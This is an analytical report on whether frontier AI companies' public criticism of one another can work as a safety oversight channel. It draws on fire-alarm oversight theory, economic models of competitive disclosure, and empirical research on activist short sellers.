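# Can Competitors' Public Attacks on Each Other Work as an Oversight Channel for AI Labs?

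## How could one AI company act as a check on another?

The companies that build the most advanced AI models often criticise one another in public, and much of the criticism concerns safety. In early 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising campaign "clearly dishonest". In a memo leaked soon afterwards, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told employees that OpenAI's messaging was "mendacious" and "safety theater", as Goldman recounts in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (2026).

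An AI company understands its competitors' work better than a legislator or a newspaper reader does, and it has good reason to look for faults. It has equally good reason to exaggerate them, so its public attacks may bring true and useful safety information to people who can act on it, or they may be mostly noise and smear. Other industries have long dealt with accusers who profit from their accusations, such as investors who bet that a share price will fall and then publish criticism of the company, and firms that challenge each other's advertisements or report competitors to regulators. The record of these accusers offers some guide to what to expect from AI companies.

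### AI companies and the people who check them

Frontier AI companies, or AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of what outsiders know about the safety of these models comes from two kinds of document. A company publishes a system card, also called a model card, to report how it tested a particular model and what risks it found. It publishes a safety framework to state in advance which dangers it will test for and which safeguards it will apply if the tests find them.

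The company writes both the framework and the system card itself, and it can rewrite the framework. Goldman reports that by March 2026, Anthropic had revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to say that it would no longer unilaterally hold back from developing a model merely because it did not yet know how to make that model safe. Still, a framework gives outsiders commitments to hold a company to. They can compare it with the system card to see whether the company reported the tests it had promised to run.

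A company's own staff are the first to check its models, since they design the tests and see the raw results. Some speak out. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, wrote that safety culture there had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and left for Anthropic in mid-2024. Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute and outside evaluators such as the non-profit METR also examine models, but they often depend on access that the companies agree to give. Journalists can obtain documents and talk to insiders, but they can rarely rerun the tests. Courts can compel a company to hand over evidence, but only after somebody sues, which may be long after the model went on sale.

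Goldman wrote in March 2026 that the world was in effect relying on the AI industry to regulate itself, because the US government was doing little to regulate AI and international efforts had largely stalled. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed voluntary commitments and had at times tested each other's models for safety, an arrangement known as cross-evaluation. Goldman worried that leaders who so plainly dislike each other would not cooperate on safety for long. But if the companies will not cooperate, their hostility might itself act as a partial check.

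### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists call oversight that relies on interested outsiders "fire alarm" oversight. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) contrasts it with "police patrol" oversight as a way for the US Congress to monitor the federal agencies that carry out its laws. In police patrol oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading agency documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing in the field and holding hearings (Magazinnik, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, MIT lecture slides). These activities are all expensive. In fire alarm oversight, Congress sets up a system through which citizens and interest groups can watch the agencies and complain. It gives them access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, and it helps them act together.

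McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that members of Congress want to be re-elected, and so want credit for fixing problems and no blame for causing them. Members should therefore prefer alarms to patrols. On patrol they spend hours on matters that no voter cares about, whereas an alarm alerts them to somebody's grievance, and the member who deals with it can take the credit. Interest groups also do most of the monitoring. A Congress that seems to be neglecting its agencies may therefore be overseeing them quite well, although Congress also does a great deal of patrolling unprompted. Agencies that expect an alarm also have a reason to behave before anyone raises one.

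Governments sometimes build such alarms on purpose. An environmental agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement let private parties trigger an investigation by alleging that a member country was failing to enforce its own environmental laws. Complainants needed no power over the country because a commission received their complaints. An AI executive who attacks a competitor in an interview may have no such body to address.

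Elections offer a closer parallel to commercial rivalry. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) define a fire alarm as a reliable, easily noticed warning of bad performance that requires almost nothing of the person in charge, and they call whoever sounds it a sentinel. For voters, the most eager sentinel is the candidate who wants the incumbent's seat. Cameron and Gordon quote the political scientist Douglas Arnold, who observed that nearly all challengers search an incumbent's voting record for something to use.

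A competing AI company looks like a promising sentinel for much the same reasons. Its researchers run safety tests on their own models, so they have the expertise to notice when a system card leaves out a test that any serious lab would have run. It also has the money to test a competitor's public products at length and to hire lawyers if it finds a problem. And it has a motive, because customers and employees who lose faith in one lab may well go to another. Ordinary users are in a worse position. Cameron and Gordon point out that voters who inform themselves supply a public good on which everyone else can free-ride. The same is true of a customer who spends a month testing whether a chatbot is safe, whereas a competitor may expect the results to bring in enough new business to cover the cost of the testing.

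Self-interest also distorts what a sentinel reports. Cameron and Gordon describe work by Canice Prendergast on government agencies whose clients complain when they are wrongly refused a benefit but keep quiet when they are wrongly granted one. Students likewise complain about grades that are too low but not about grades that are too high. An AI company could similarly be expected to report a competitor's failings but keep quiet about any it shares. Research on appeals courts points to another problem. A dissenting judge can alert the Supreme Court when a panel strays from the Court's doctrine, but a judge with extreme views dissents so often, over such small departures, that the Court may stop listening.

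Cameron and Gordon nevertheless reach a fairly hopeful conclusion about challengers. In their model, voters can learn a great deal from a challenger's alarm, especially when it is combined with the incumbent's own disclosures. An activist's alarm is more prone to the bias that Prendergast described. But Cameron and Gordon add "an enormous caveat" that voters must be able to verify the information with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent calls the charge fake and voters often ignore it, whether or not it was true. They therefore put great weight on fact-checkers and investigative reporters.

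That caveat is harder to satisfy in AI than in politics, because a legislator's votes are public, while much of the evidence about a model's safety is in internal test logs. AI companies also have a weaker and more selective motive to attack each other than candidates do, though the motive is real. In a two-candidate race, whatever hurts the incumbent helps the challenger. An AI company that scares away a competitor's customers may see them go to a third company or give up on AI products altogether, and it may bring new regulation on the whole industry, including itself.

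### The rivalry of 2026

Commercial pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known antagonists, rose sharply during 2026. OpenAI had roughly three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic led by $17 billion to $10 billion, according to Pejic's *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026). Pejic puts Anthropic first among businesses that pay for direct access to models and OpenAI first among consumers, where Google, which owns its own chips, cloud and distribution, is gaining on OpenAI. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), and OpenAI followed a week later. Each hoped that listing first would let it shape how investors valued the two companies, and executives on both sides pressed their advisers for news of the other's plans, according to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026).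 SpaceX, which by then owned xAI's Grok models, was also about to list, so three very large AI listings were expected within months, as Dina noted in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (2026). In September Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year, citing unfinished work on safety and alignment, according to Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). On 18 November, Katz's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (2026) was published. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

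### What counts as a rival attack

In this report, a rival attack is a public negative claim by one AI company, or by its executives or staff, about another's conduct, products or honesty. These attacks differ in who makes them, whom they address, and what is at stake.

The narrowest kind is a staff member's technical criticism. For example, a researcher might point out that a competitor released a model without a system card, or show that a simple change of wording gets past the model's safeguards. These researchers put their own reputations behind the claim, and may not have their employer's approval. The line between insider and competitor is blurry because people move between labs. Leike based his criticism of OpenAI on what he had seen as an insider, but by the time some people read it, he was working for Anthropic, a competitor.

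An executive's remark, in an interview or a post, reaches far more people and usually comes with less evidence. An advertisement is more deliberate because the company pays for it, its lawyers have probably read it, and advertising law applies. An advertisement that compares a product with an identifiable competitor's counts as comparative advertising. A leaked memo differs from these because its author was ostensibly writing to colleagues. Amodei apparently sent his to all of Anthropic's employees on Slack. Readers may get a franker opinion than any press office would release, but they cannot easily tell whether the author expected the memo to leak.

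In the remaining forms, the accuser goes to an authority. In a lawsuit, the accuser presents allegations to a judge and may gain the power to demand documents from the other side. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024. In a formal complaint, the accuser asks a regulator to investigate. This costs less than a lawsuit, and the public may hear of it late or never. Some complaints are strategic, meaning that the complainant wants to delay or burden a competitor and cares little whether the complaint has merit.

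The subject of an attack matters as much as its form. Safety criticism concerns the risk that a company's models or practices will cause serious harm: what it tested, which safeguards it put in place, how well it protects its systems, and whether it described all this honestly. Complaints that a competitor's model costs too much or writes poor code are commercial, and complaints that its chief executive has courted the wrong politicians are political. Real attacks mix these subjects. Amodei wrote his memo just after OpenAI had announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon, and after the Secretary of War had said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for failing to reach a similar one. A charge of "safety theater" made then concerns safety, a lost contract and relations with the government, and a reader has to separate out the safety claim before anyone can check it.

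### Five tests for an accusation

An oversight channel carries information about a company's failures to someone who can check it and act on it. Whether a rival's attack can serve as one depends on the answers to five questions, which also apply to a short seller's report or a complaint about an advertisement.

1. Does the accuser have information that others lack? An engineer who has spent weeks testing a competitor's model may have some; an executive commenting on this morning's headlines probably has none.
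2. Does the accuser gain by being accurate? A company that wants to sell to the same banks for years needs them to believe its next warning, while one that wants to spoil a single deal needs them to believe it only until they sign.
3. Can an outsider check the claim? "They published no system card for this model" takes minutes to settle, and "they do not care about safety" cannot be settled at all.
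4. Does a false claim cost the accuser anything? A false statement of fact in an advertisement can end in court, but a sneer on a podcast usually ends in a sneer back.
5. Can anyone act on a true claim? A regulator can order a fix and a large customer can cancel a contract; people who merely follow the quarrel online can do neither.

A claim that does well on the first question tends to do poorly on the third. Anyone can verify that a system card is missing, so a competitor knows no more about it than a journalist does and can add little except attention. Outsiders often cannot confirm information that only a competitor might have, perhaps from an engineer it has just hired, without the accused company's help.

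## When do accusers with something to gain tell the truth?

Courts rely on people with a stake in the outcome. A prosecutor wants a conviction and a defence lawyer wants an acquittal, and the hope is that a jury learns more from their contest than from either alone. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) gives conditions under which competing parties lead even a naive judge to the right decision. The parties must know the facts, be able to prove what they know, and have conflicting interests. AI companies that attack each other only partly meet these conditions, so it matters how much goes wrong when a condition fails.

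### When competing parties reveal everything

Suppose an AI company has released a model, and a judge, such as a regulator, a court or a large customer, must decide whether to act against it. The model either has a serious problem (state S) or does not (state N), and both the company and a rival know which. Each can show the judge proof or keep quiet, but neither can forge proof. The rival wants the judge to know about S, so it shows its proof if S is true. The company likewise shows its proof if N is true. The judge sees proof either way and doesn't need to consider anyone's motives.

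Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) state the general result in *Competition in Persuasion*. If, for every possible state of the world, some party wants that state known, then full revelation is the only equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no party would gain by changing its own behaviour alone.

A shrewd judge might not need the rival. A company with excellent test results will publish them, so the judge can assume that a silent company has something worse. Companies with fairly good results then publish too, to avoid being mistaken for the bad ones, and so on until only the worst are silent. Economists call this unravelling. But it works only if the judge draws conclusions from silence. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain in *Sequential Advocacy* that Milgrom and Roberts also considered an unsophisticated judge, who learns only what somebody shows her. She benefits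 from several parties with conflicting interests, because one of them is likely to show her what another would hide.

Real people seem to fall somewhere between the two. *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, by Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, reports an experiment in which sellers often disclosed only selected facts about what they were selling. Buyers bid more cautiously as a result, but not cautiously enough. Competition led sellers to disclose more.

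### What goes wrong when a condition fails

A company's silence is weaker evidence of a problem when the company may not know whether its model has one. Suppose one model in five has a serious problem, and a company learns the truth about its own model with probability 0.75, then publishes good news and hides bad news. A silent company either has a model with a problem (probability 0.2) or has a sound model but never ran the right test (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2). To a judge, silence therefore raises the chance of a problem only to one half, whereas it would raise it to certainty if companies always knew. A rival helps only to the extent that it knows about problems the company has not disclosed.

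When accusers can't prove their claims, the outcome depends on how much they lose by lying. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, studied two fully informed parties who want opposite decisions from a judge. The judge learns everything if lying is impossible, but nothing if lying has no consequences, since each party would then make the same claim whatever the truth. In the cases between, each party loses more the more it exaggerates, perhaps in credibility or in the effort of making the claim look plausible. In a simple version, an accuser gains u from winning and loses k for each step of exaggeration, so it never exaggerates by more than u/k steps. If winning is worth $10 million and each step costs $2 million, the limit is five steps. Vaccari found that, within that limit, both parties sometimes tell the truth and sometimes exaggerate, so the judge learns something from their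 reports but cannot reliably infer the facts and still makes mistakes.

Competitors may not have the conflicting interests that are needed, because both can have good reason to keep the same kind of secret. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies. Each company's drug works well for a given patient with probability 0.2. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if the better drug is more likely than not to work for them. Each company can keep quiet or publish a test that tells every patient whether its own drug would work. The table shows the share of all patients who buy from Company 1, then the share who buy from Company 2.

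| | Company 2 keeps quiet | Company 2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 keeps quiet | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 publishes | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Company 1 sells more by keeping quiet, whether Company 2 also keeps quiet (25% against 20%) or publishes (40% against 34%). The same holds for Company 2, so neither publishes, even though both would sell more if both did. If they acted as a cartel to maximise joint sales, they would both publish, and patients would learn more than they do when the companies compete.

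The result changes if each company can also publish a test of the other's drug. If neither company has published anything, Company 1 can raise its own share from 25% to 40% by exposing Company 2's drug. Company 2 can do the same, and full publication becomes an equilibrium. Competition informs patients in this example only because the companies are free to talk about each other's products, which makes it a very strong theoretical case for rival attacks.

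How much competition reveals depends on whether rivals can get the evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is guaranteed to reveal at least as much as collusion only when each party could supply alone any additional evidence that the parties could supply together. A drug company that is not allowed to run trials on a competitor's drug does not meet that condition, and neither does an AI company that can question a competitor's public model but cannot read its internal test logs. If two AI companies share a weakness, perhaps because they train their models in the same way, there may also be nobody who wants it known.

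Speaking up can also be expensive, even for a party with proof, which may have to pay lawyers or give away a trade secret. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) found in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that adding a second party can then leave the judge worse off, even if the two parties want opposite things. When disclosure is expensive, a party withholds moderately helpful evidence, and the judge thinks a little worse of its case than that evidence warrants. With a second party involved, the first expects the other side's evidence to bring the judge closer to the truth, on average. It therefore expects silence to hurt it less and discloses less often, and the judge can lose more information this way than the second party adds.

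The effect reverses when hiding evidence, rather than disclosing it, costs money. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which the US road safety regulator fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A party facing such a penalty hides evidence only if doing so leaves the judge with too favorable a view of its case. A second party's evidence would tend to correct that view, making concealment less attractive. Disclosure duties and rivals should therefore make each other more effective.

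### Why a partisan may dig harder than a neutral investigator

The discussion so far has assumed that the parties already have their information. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked who will look for it. In their argument, as Beniers and colleagues summarise it, a decision maker wants to hear the cases for and against a change. She cannot write a contract that pays investigators for effort or evidence, because a court could not verify either. She can only pay them based on her final decision.

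Paying one neutral investigator only when the decision-maker moves away from the status quo discourages him from searching both sides. If he finds evidence on one side and stops there, she moves and he earns his reward. If he goes on to find equally good evidence on the other side, the two cancel out, she returns to the status quo, and he looks as if he had found nothing, so he would do better to stop looking after his first success.

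Some arithmetic shows the size of the problem. Let x be the chance that a search on one side turns up evidence, and K the cost of the search. With two advocates, each earns a reward w only if the decision goes her way, which happens when she finds evidence and her opponent does not. She will search if

x(1 − x)w ≥ K.

With x = 0.4, the reward must be about 4.2K. Each advocate collects it with probability 0.24, so she earns K on average, which equals the cost of her work. The average total payment to the two advocates is 2K.

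Now suppose one investigator plans both searches in advance and receives a reward w for any move away from the status quo. One search produces such a move with probability 0.4, and two searches do so with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The second search adds only 0.08 to his chance of being paid, so w must be at least 12.5K for him to do it. His expected pay is then 6K, three times what the advocates cost for the same work.

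A rival AI company acts as an unhired advocate that is rewarded by customers who switch and searches only for faults. That is fine as long as the accused company searches just as hard for evidence in its own favor and the judge listens to both. Beniers and colleagues point out that if one side finds evidence early, the other may give up, since the best it can then achieve is the status quo. They suggest letting the two sides search in turn, so that the second side's reward can depend on what the first has found. An accusation followed by a reply has roughly this order, although it takes longer. Unlike the advocates they describe, however, a competitor can certainly hide what it finds.

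### Reputation and half-truths

An accuser who wants people to believe the next warning has a reason to be right about this one. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, showed that this reason is not enough to keep accusers honest. They studied people who make public announcements about an asset they have private information about. Klumpp (2006), in *Communication in Financial Markets with Several Informed Traders*, describes how such a person can profit by lying. A trader who privately knows that a company is doing well first sells its shares short (borrowing them to sell, hoping to buy them back for less). He then announces bad news. The price falls, he buys the shares back at a profit, and he uses the money to buy more. When the good news comes out, he profits again.

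The trader can manipulate the price only if the public thinks he might be honest, or if he deals with the same people repeatedly and can build a reputation. Otherwise they would ignore him. Benabou and Laroque argue that false reports need not destroy his reputation, because private information is noisy. Honest people are sometimes wrong too, so a false report does not prove dishonesty, and an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without anybody fully finding him out.

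For instance, take an honest critic whose information is right 80% of the time, and an opportunist with equally good information who reports the opposite of it one time in five. The opportunist's reports turn out right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The public starts out 70% confident that a certain critic is honest, and then one of his reports proves wrong. Their confidence should fall to

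(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.32) ≈ 0.59.

A correct report would have raised trust in the critic to about 0.73. After an error, he loses some trust but can regain it. If honest critics never made mistakes, a single error would have shown that he was dishonest. Warnings about AI safety look much more like the case where honest critics sometimes make mistakes, since a rival who predicts that a model will cause harm can be honest but wrong, and may not learn for a long time whether the prediction was correct.

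More accusers can help. Klumpp extended the model to many informed traders and found that, when there are enough of them, each truthfully reports whether his news is good or bad. The other traders' reports pull the price close to the truth, so one trader can't move it far by lying and does better to bet on what he knows and announce it. But he still can't credibly say how strong his evidence is, because a mildly worried trader would gain by sounding alarmed. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, far fewer than this result needs. Even so, a judge who hears a rival's alarm might reasonably believe that the rival has found something bad, but discount its claims about how bad.

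An accuser with something to gain need not lie. *A Theory of Investors' Disclosure* (Gao and Lu, 2024) models an investor who can publish only true information but can leave some of it out. In its example, a coffee chain's customers have started buying fewer items per order, which is bad news if regular customers are losing interest but good news if the chain is attracting new customers who place small orders. The investor may notice this red flag, and if he does, he may also learn the explanation. He bets on a rise or a fall in the share price, publishes as much of what he knows as he likes, and then closes his bet. He therefore wants to move the price as far as possible in either direction.

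Gao and Lu found that an investor who has spotted a red flag always publishes it, although he could pretend to have found nothing. He publishes the explanation for it only if the explanation is very bad, which deepens the fall in price, or very good, in which case he bets on a rise. He withholds a moderate explanation because it would merely cancel the red flag. As a result, he sometimes drives the price down even though the full story is mildly good news.

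To put numbers on this, let the market value the company at 1.0 to begin with. The red flag by itself brings the price down to 0.6, whereas the red flag with its explanation would bring it to 1.1. If nobody else reveals the explanation, the investor makes 0.4 by betting on a fall and publishing half the story, against 0.1 by betting on a rise and publishing all of it. Now suppose that journalists, analysts or other investors reveal the true value with probability q before he closes his bet. His expected profit from the half-truth becomes

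1 − [1.1q + 0.6(1 − q)] = 0.4 − 0.5q.

Once q exceeds 0.6, he prefers to tell the whole story. This calculation holds the market's reaction to the red flag fixed. Gao and Lu let the reaction adjust and also find that misleading reports become rarer as outside sources improve.

The accused company's reply is a less dependable way to prevent misleading reports. When companies can explain red flags more often, investors become more suspicious of a company that doesn't, so an unexplained red flag does more damage. In most of Gao and Lu's numerical examples, the prospect of a reply still discouraged misleading reports, but in some it encouraged them.

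This model overestimates how candid AI companies will be when they accuse competitors. The investor can profit from good news by betting on a rise, so he publishes reassuring context when it is overwhelming. A company can't profit that way from good news about its competitor. It will want to leave out reassuring context whether it is moderate or overwhelming, so nearly all the pressure to include it has to come from others.

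### How much should an accusation change a judge's mind?

Bayes' rule gives the chance of a problem once an accusation has arrived. Write A for an accusation. Then

P(S | A) = P(A | S)P(S) / [P(A | S)P(S) + P(A | N)P(N)].

Suppose 20% of models have a serious problem, and a rival accuses half of those models and a quarter of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, the rival accuses 100 of the 200 that have a problem and 200 of the 800 that don't. So 100 of the 300 accusations are right, and an accusation raises the chance that a model has a problem from 20% to about 33%. Of the 700 models the rival doesn't accuse, 100 have a problem, so silence lowers the chance to about 14%.

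If a penalty cuts the rate at which the rival accuses sound models to 0.05, the rival still accuses 100 of the bad models but only 40 of the sound ones. An accusation now raises the chance of a problem to 100/140, or about 0.71, and silence lowers it to about 0.12.

After an accusation, the judge multiplies the initial odds of a problem (1 to 4) by the ratio of the accusation rate when there is a problem to the rate when there isn't. The penalty raises this ratio from 0.5/0.25 = 2 to 0.5/0.05 = 10. This improvement assumes that the penalty deters only baseless accusations. If fear of being sued also cut true reports from 0.5 to 0.1, the ratio would fall back to 2 and an accusation would again mean only a 1/3 chance of a problem. Silence would be less informative than before, because it would leave the chance of a problem at 0.19, hardly lower than the initial 0.20.

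*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) supports the optimistic version. It compares a judge who hears one biased source with a judge who hears two sources biased in opposite directions. The second source helps if the penalty it faces for misreporting is high enough. As that penalty rises, the errors that the second source introduces disappear, while it still limits how far the first can mislead the judge. The model assumes that a truthful report costs nothing, but a real company that tells the truth may still have to pay to defend itself in court. That cost resembles the one that made a second party harmful in the model of Kartik and colleagues, so a rule that punishes misreporting needs to recognise truthful reports reliably.

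The result also depends on how common serious problems are. If only one model in fifty had one, an accusation would raise the chance that the accused model did to only about 0.17, even with the penalty. The judge also has to know roughly how often the rival accuses without cause, which is hard for anyone who has seen only a few of its accusations. A second accusation adds information only if it rests on separate evidence. Two independent accusers, each with the original ratio of 2, would raise the chance to 0.5, but a second company that merely repeats the first leaves it at 1/3.

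A probability of 1/3 would be a poor basis for a judge to ban a model, but it could be an excellent reason to spend a week testing one, if the test is cheap and the problem would be serious. Unreliable accusers can therefore still be useful if there is an inspector to follow up on their claims.

### Why rivals may say nothing

The calculation assumes that a rival reports about half of the real problems it could, but it might choose to report far fewer. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when parties speak in turn, each may withhold something it would like to reveal because it expects the others to respond with revelations of their own. Gao and Lu make a similar point about investors, who might withhold even a red flag to avoid a costly response from the company.

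Competitors who meet year after year have more to lose from starting a fight. Let a company gain g from one attack, and let the feud that follows cost it c in every later year. If it values next year at a fraction δ of this year, the feud costs δc/(1 − δ) in total. It attacks only if

g > δc/(1 − δ).

With g = 10 and c = 2, a company that sets δ at 0.9 expects to lose 18 from the feud and doesn't attack. One that sets δ at 0.8 expects to lose 8 and attacks. So a truce is most likely to break when one side cares unusually much about the present, for example because it is about to run out of money or compete for a single enormous contract. A truce is also fragile when one side has little to hide, since c is then small. Two companies with equally bad secrets have the strongest reason to leave each other alone, and they are the two that a judge would most like to hear about. Under a perfect truce,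 neither ever accuses the other, so their silence leaves the chance of a problem at 0.2.

A company may also hold back because its customers see its product and the accused company's as much the same. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example of two food companies, only one of which uses genetically modified ingredients. Doubts about the safety of these ingredients badly hurt the company that uses them and slightly help the other. The first company therefore researches their safety as thoroughly as it can, while the second does no research because it benefits from the doubt. If the first company cannot settle the matter alone, the public ends up knowing less than if the two had worked together to maximise their joint profits. These effects on demand are assumed, not measured, but they show what an accuser has to weigh.

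A scandal can bring a competitor new customers from the accused company, but it can also turn people off the product altogether, including the competitor's own customers. If the accused company loses L customers, a share s of them move to the accuser, and a share h of the accuser's M existing customers leave, the accuser gains customers overall when sL > hM. For example, if 100 customers leave the accused company, 60 of them switch to the accuser, and the accuser loses 10% of its own 200, it has a net gain of 40 customers. If only 20 switch and the accuser loses 20% of its own, it has a net loss of 20.

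The accuser can partly control these numbers by choosing what to allege. "They lied about their tests" singles out one company and keeps h low. "Nobody can reliably control models like these" gives customers reason to doubt the accuser's models as well. A profit-seeking company will therefore tend to make the first kind of accusation and avoid the second, even if the second describes the greater danger.

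## How reliable are activist short sellers?

Short sellers bet that a company's share price will fall. Most do so quietly, but activist short sellers publish critical reports and urge other investors to sell. They make their living by attacking companies, but unlike competitors, they have no product of their own that a scandal could taint. Because share prices and regulators' penalties are public, researchers have been able to track what happened to companies after hundreds of these attacks.

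### How the trade works

Suppose a short seller suspects that a company has invented some of its customers. The shares trade at $50. She borrows 100,000 of them from a large investor, for a fee, and sells them for $5 million. Then she publishes her evidence. If the price drops to $40, she buys 100,000 shares for $4 million, returns them to the lender and keeps $1 million, less the fee and the cost of her research. If the price rises to $60 instead, she loses $1 million on the trade, and she could lose far more because there is no limit to how high a share price can go.

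The prospect of making that $1 million gives her a reason to fund work that few others would. She could spend $300,000 on private investigators and still make a large profit, whereas an ordinary shareholder who learned the same thing could only sell and avoid a loss.

It also gives her a reason to exaggerate. Say the price will drop to $40 on the day she publishes, whether or not the charge is true. Over the following year it will sink to $20 if the charge is true and climb back to $50 if it is false. By covering on the first day she makes $10 a share either way. By holding on for the year, and paying $5 a share in borrowing fees, she makes $25 if she is right and loses $5 if she is wrong. If p is the chance that she is right, holding on pays better when

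25p − 5(1 − p) > 10,

that is, when p is above one half. A critic who covers at once therefore earns as much from a false report as from a true one, at least until readers stop believing her. A critic who holds on has money riding on the truth.

To "short and distort" is to publish false or misleading criticism of a company to profit from a temporary fall in its share price. US law gives critics some reason to avoid this. Brendel and Ryans (2021), in *Responding to Activist Short Sellers*, explain that a false statement in a report can expose its author to a charge of securities fraud, and that the company can sue for defamation. To win, the company must show that the short seller negligently or maliciously presented a falsehood to others as fact, and that the company suffered damage. Some companies also sue over accurate reports, hoping the critic will withdraw them to avoid legal bills.

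### What happened to the accused companies

Brendel and Ryans gathered 351 reports on US-listed companies that 25 short sellers published between 1996 and 2018. The number of reports jumped from about 2.5 a year until 2009 to an average of 35 a year afterwards. The sample covers only short sellers who published more than once and disclosed that they were betting against the company, so it leaves out people who post a single anonymous rumour.

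Of the 351 reports, 54% alleged securities fraud and 65% raised at least one accounting problem. In 55%, the short sellers presented new evidence from outside the company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), typically from private investigators or from local and foreign records that are hard to find online. The other 45% reinterpreted what the company had already filed. From the day before publication to 60 days after it, the target's shares returned 17% less than expected on average. Earlier work by Ljungqvist and Qian, and by Appel and Fos on hedge funds' campaigns, also found that prices fell when such critics published.

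The averages hide large differences between critics, as these five show.

| Short seller | Reports | Alleged fraud | New evidence | Company responded | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spruce Point | 42 | 64% | 93% | 21% | −14% |
| Citron Research | 29 | 41% | 59% | 34% | −23% |
| Asensio & Co. | 24 | 46% | 0% | 50% | −33% |
| Muddy Waters | 16 | 75% | 88% | 75% | −19% |
| Bronte Capital | 15 | 47% | 0% | 13% | −9% |

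Asensio's reports contained no new evidence, yet they preceded the largest average share price fall among the five short sellers. Spruce Point nearly always presented new evidence, but its targets' share prices fell much less. The samples are small and the short sellers were active at different times, but the size of a price fall seems to be a poor guide to how much a short seller has uncovered.

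Companies responded to only 31% of the reports. They issued a public denial after 28% of all reports, gave investors further information after 12%, sued or threatened to sue after 6%, and opened an internal investigation after 4% (some did more than one of these). They were much more likely to respond when investors had taken the report seriously, with 52% of the quarter of reports with the worst returns drawing a response, against 24% of the rest. Reports with new evidence were also more likely to draw a response. No company in the sample simply admitted that the critic was right. Outside the sample, the chief executive of Gowex, a Spanish wifi provider, confessed in 2014 to falsifying its accounts soon after the short seller Gotham City Research published a report on it.

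In the unravelling argument, a judge assumes the worst of a company that keeps quiet. Here, the quiet companies' shares barely moved when the report came out, and those companies were less likely than the others to run into serious trouble later, so an outsider who took silence as an admission of guilt would often have been wrong. Most of them probably saw no need to answer a charge that investors had already dismissed, and an answer might have drawn attention to it.

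Companies that opened internal investigations were more likely than those that responded in other ways to be delisted and to face SEC enforcement over their accounts, and less likely to be acquired. Directors usually hire outside lawyers to run an investigation, which lets them keep the findings confidential. Investigations are also expensive, so directors have little reason to order one over a charge they know is frivolous. Brendel and Ryans expected companies to investigate mainly when their directors suspected fraud or couldn't rule it out, and the outcomes fit that expectation. But only about 14 of the 351 reports (4%) led to internal investigations, too few for precise estimates.

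These outcomes are an imperfect measure of whether the critics were right. The SEC weighs the likely penalty against the cost of a case before it investigates, so it will not pursue some real frauds. A damaging report can also cause some of the trouble it predicts by scaring off lenders and customers.

### What the size of the bet reveals

A short seller who believes her report should be willing to bet heavily on it. Ahn, Bushman and Patatoukas tested this idea on campaigns that accused companies of fraud, and summarised the results in *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They measured how heavily investors had shorted each target before the accusation became public. One year later, the heavily shorted targets had done 25 percentage points worse than the lightly shorted ones. The heavily shorted companies were also more likely to change auditors,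 correct their past accounts, face class-action lawsuits and lose their stock exchange listing.

The link was stronger when shorting was expensive or risky, for instance because borrowing fees were high or the share price had been rising. Ahn and colleagues argue that this is because a short seller goes public only if the expected fall is large enough to justify the cost and risk of the bet. A large bet made at a high cost therefore suggests that the seller has strong evidence.

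They also controlled for the critic's track record, so the gap doesn't just reflect a few good critics who made large bets. The same activist can publish strong reports and weak ones, and the size of the bet helps to distinguish them. Readers can't tell exactly how much the activist bet, since the data cover everyone who shorted the company, including people unconnected to the report. In October 2023 the SEC adopted rules requiring traders with large short positions to report them. Two of the five commissioners voted against the rules, doubting that they would work and warning of unintended consequences.

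### What a price rebound can prove

*Short and Distort* (2020), by Columbia law professor Joshua Mitts, examines 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on mid-sized and large companies between 2010 and 2017. Share prices dropped and then sharply reversed, as one would expect if critics had spread lies that investors later saw through. Mitts linked this pattern to trading in stock options. He also compared writing styles and concluded that some authors took a new name once investors had stopped trusting the old one.

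Ahn and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the fraud campaigns they studied. In a third of them, the price fell and then rebounded within a five-day window around the accusation. But over the long run these targets did no better than those whose prices had not rebounded, which is hard to explain if the prices rebounded because the accusations were false. The researchers also found no systematic evidence that short sellers rushed to close their positions before the rebound. This is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it looks, because one critic may close a position just as others open theirs, and because a critic can bet through options instead of borrowed shares.

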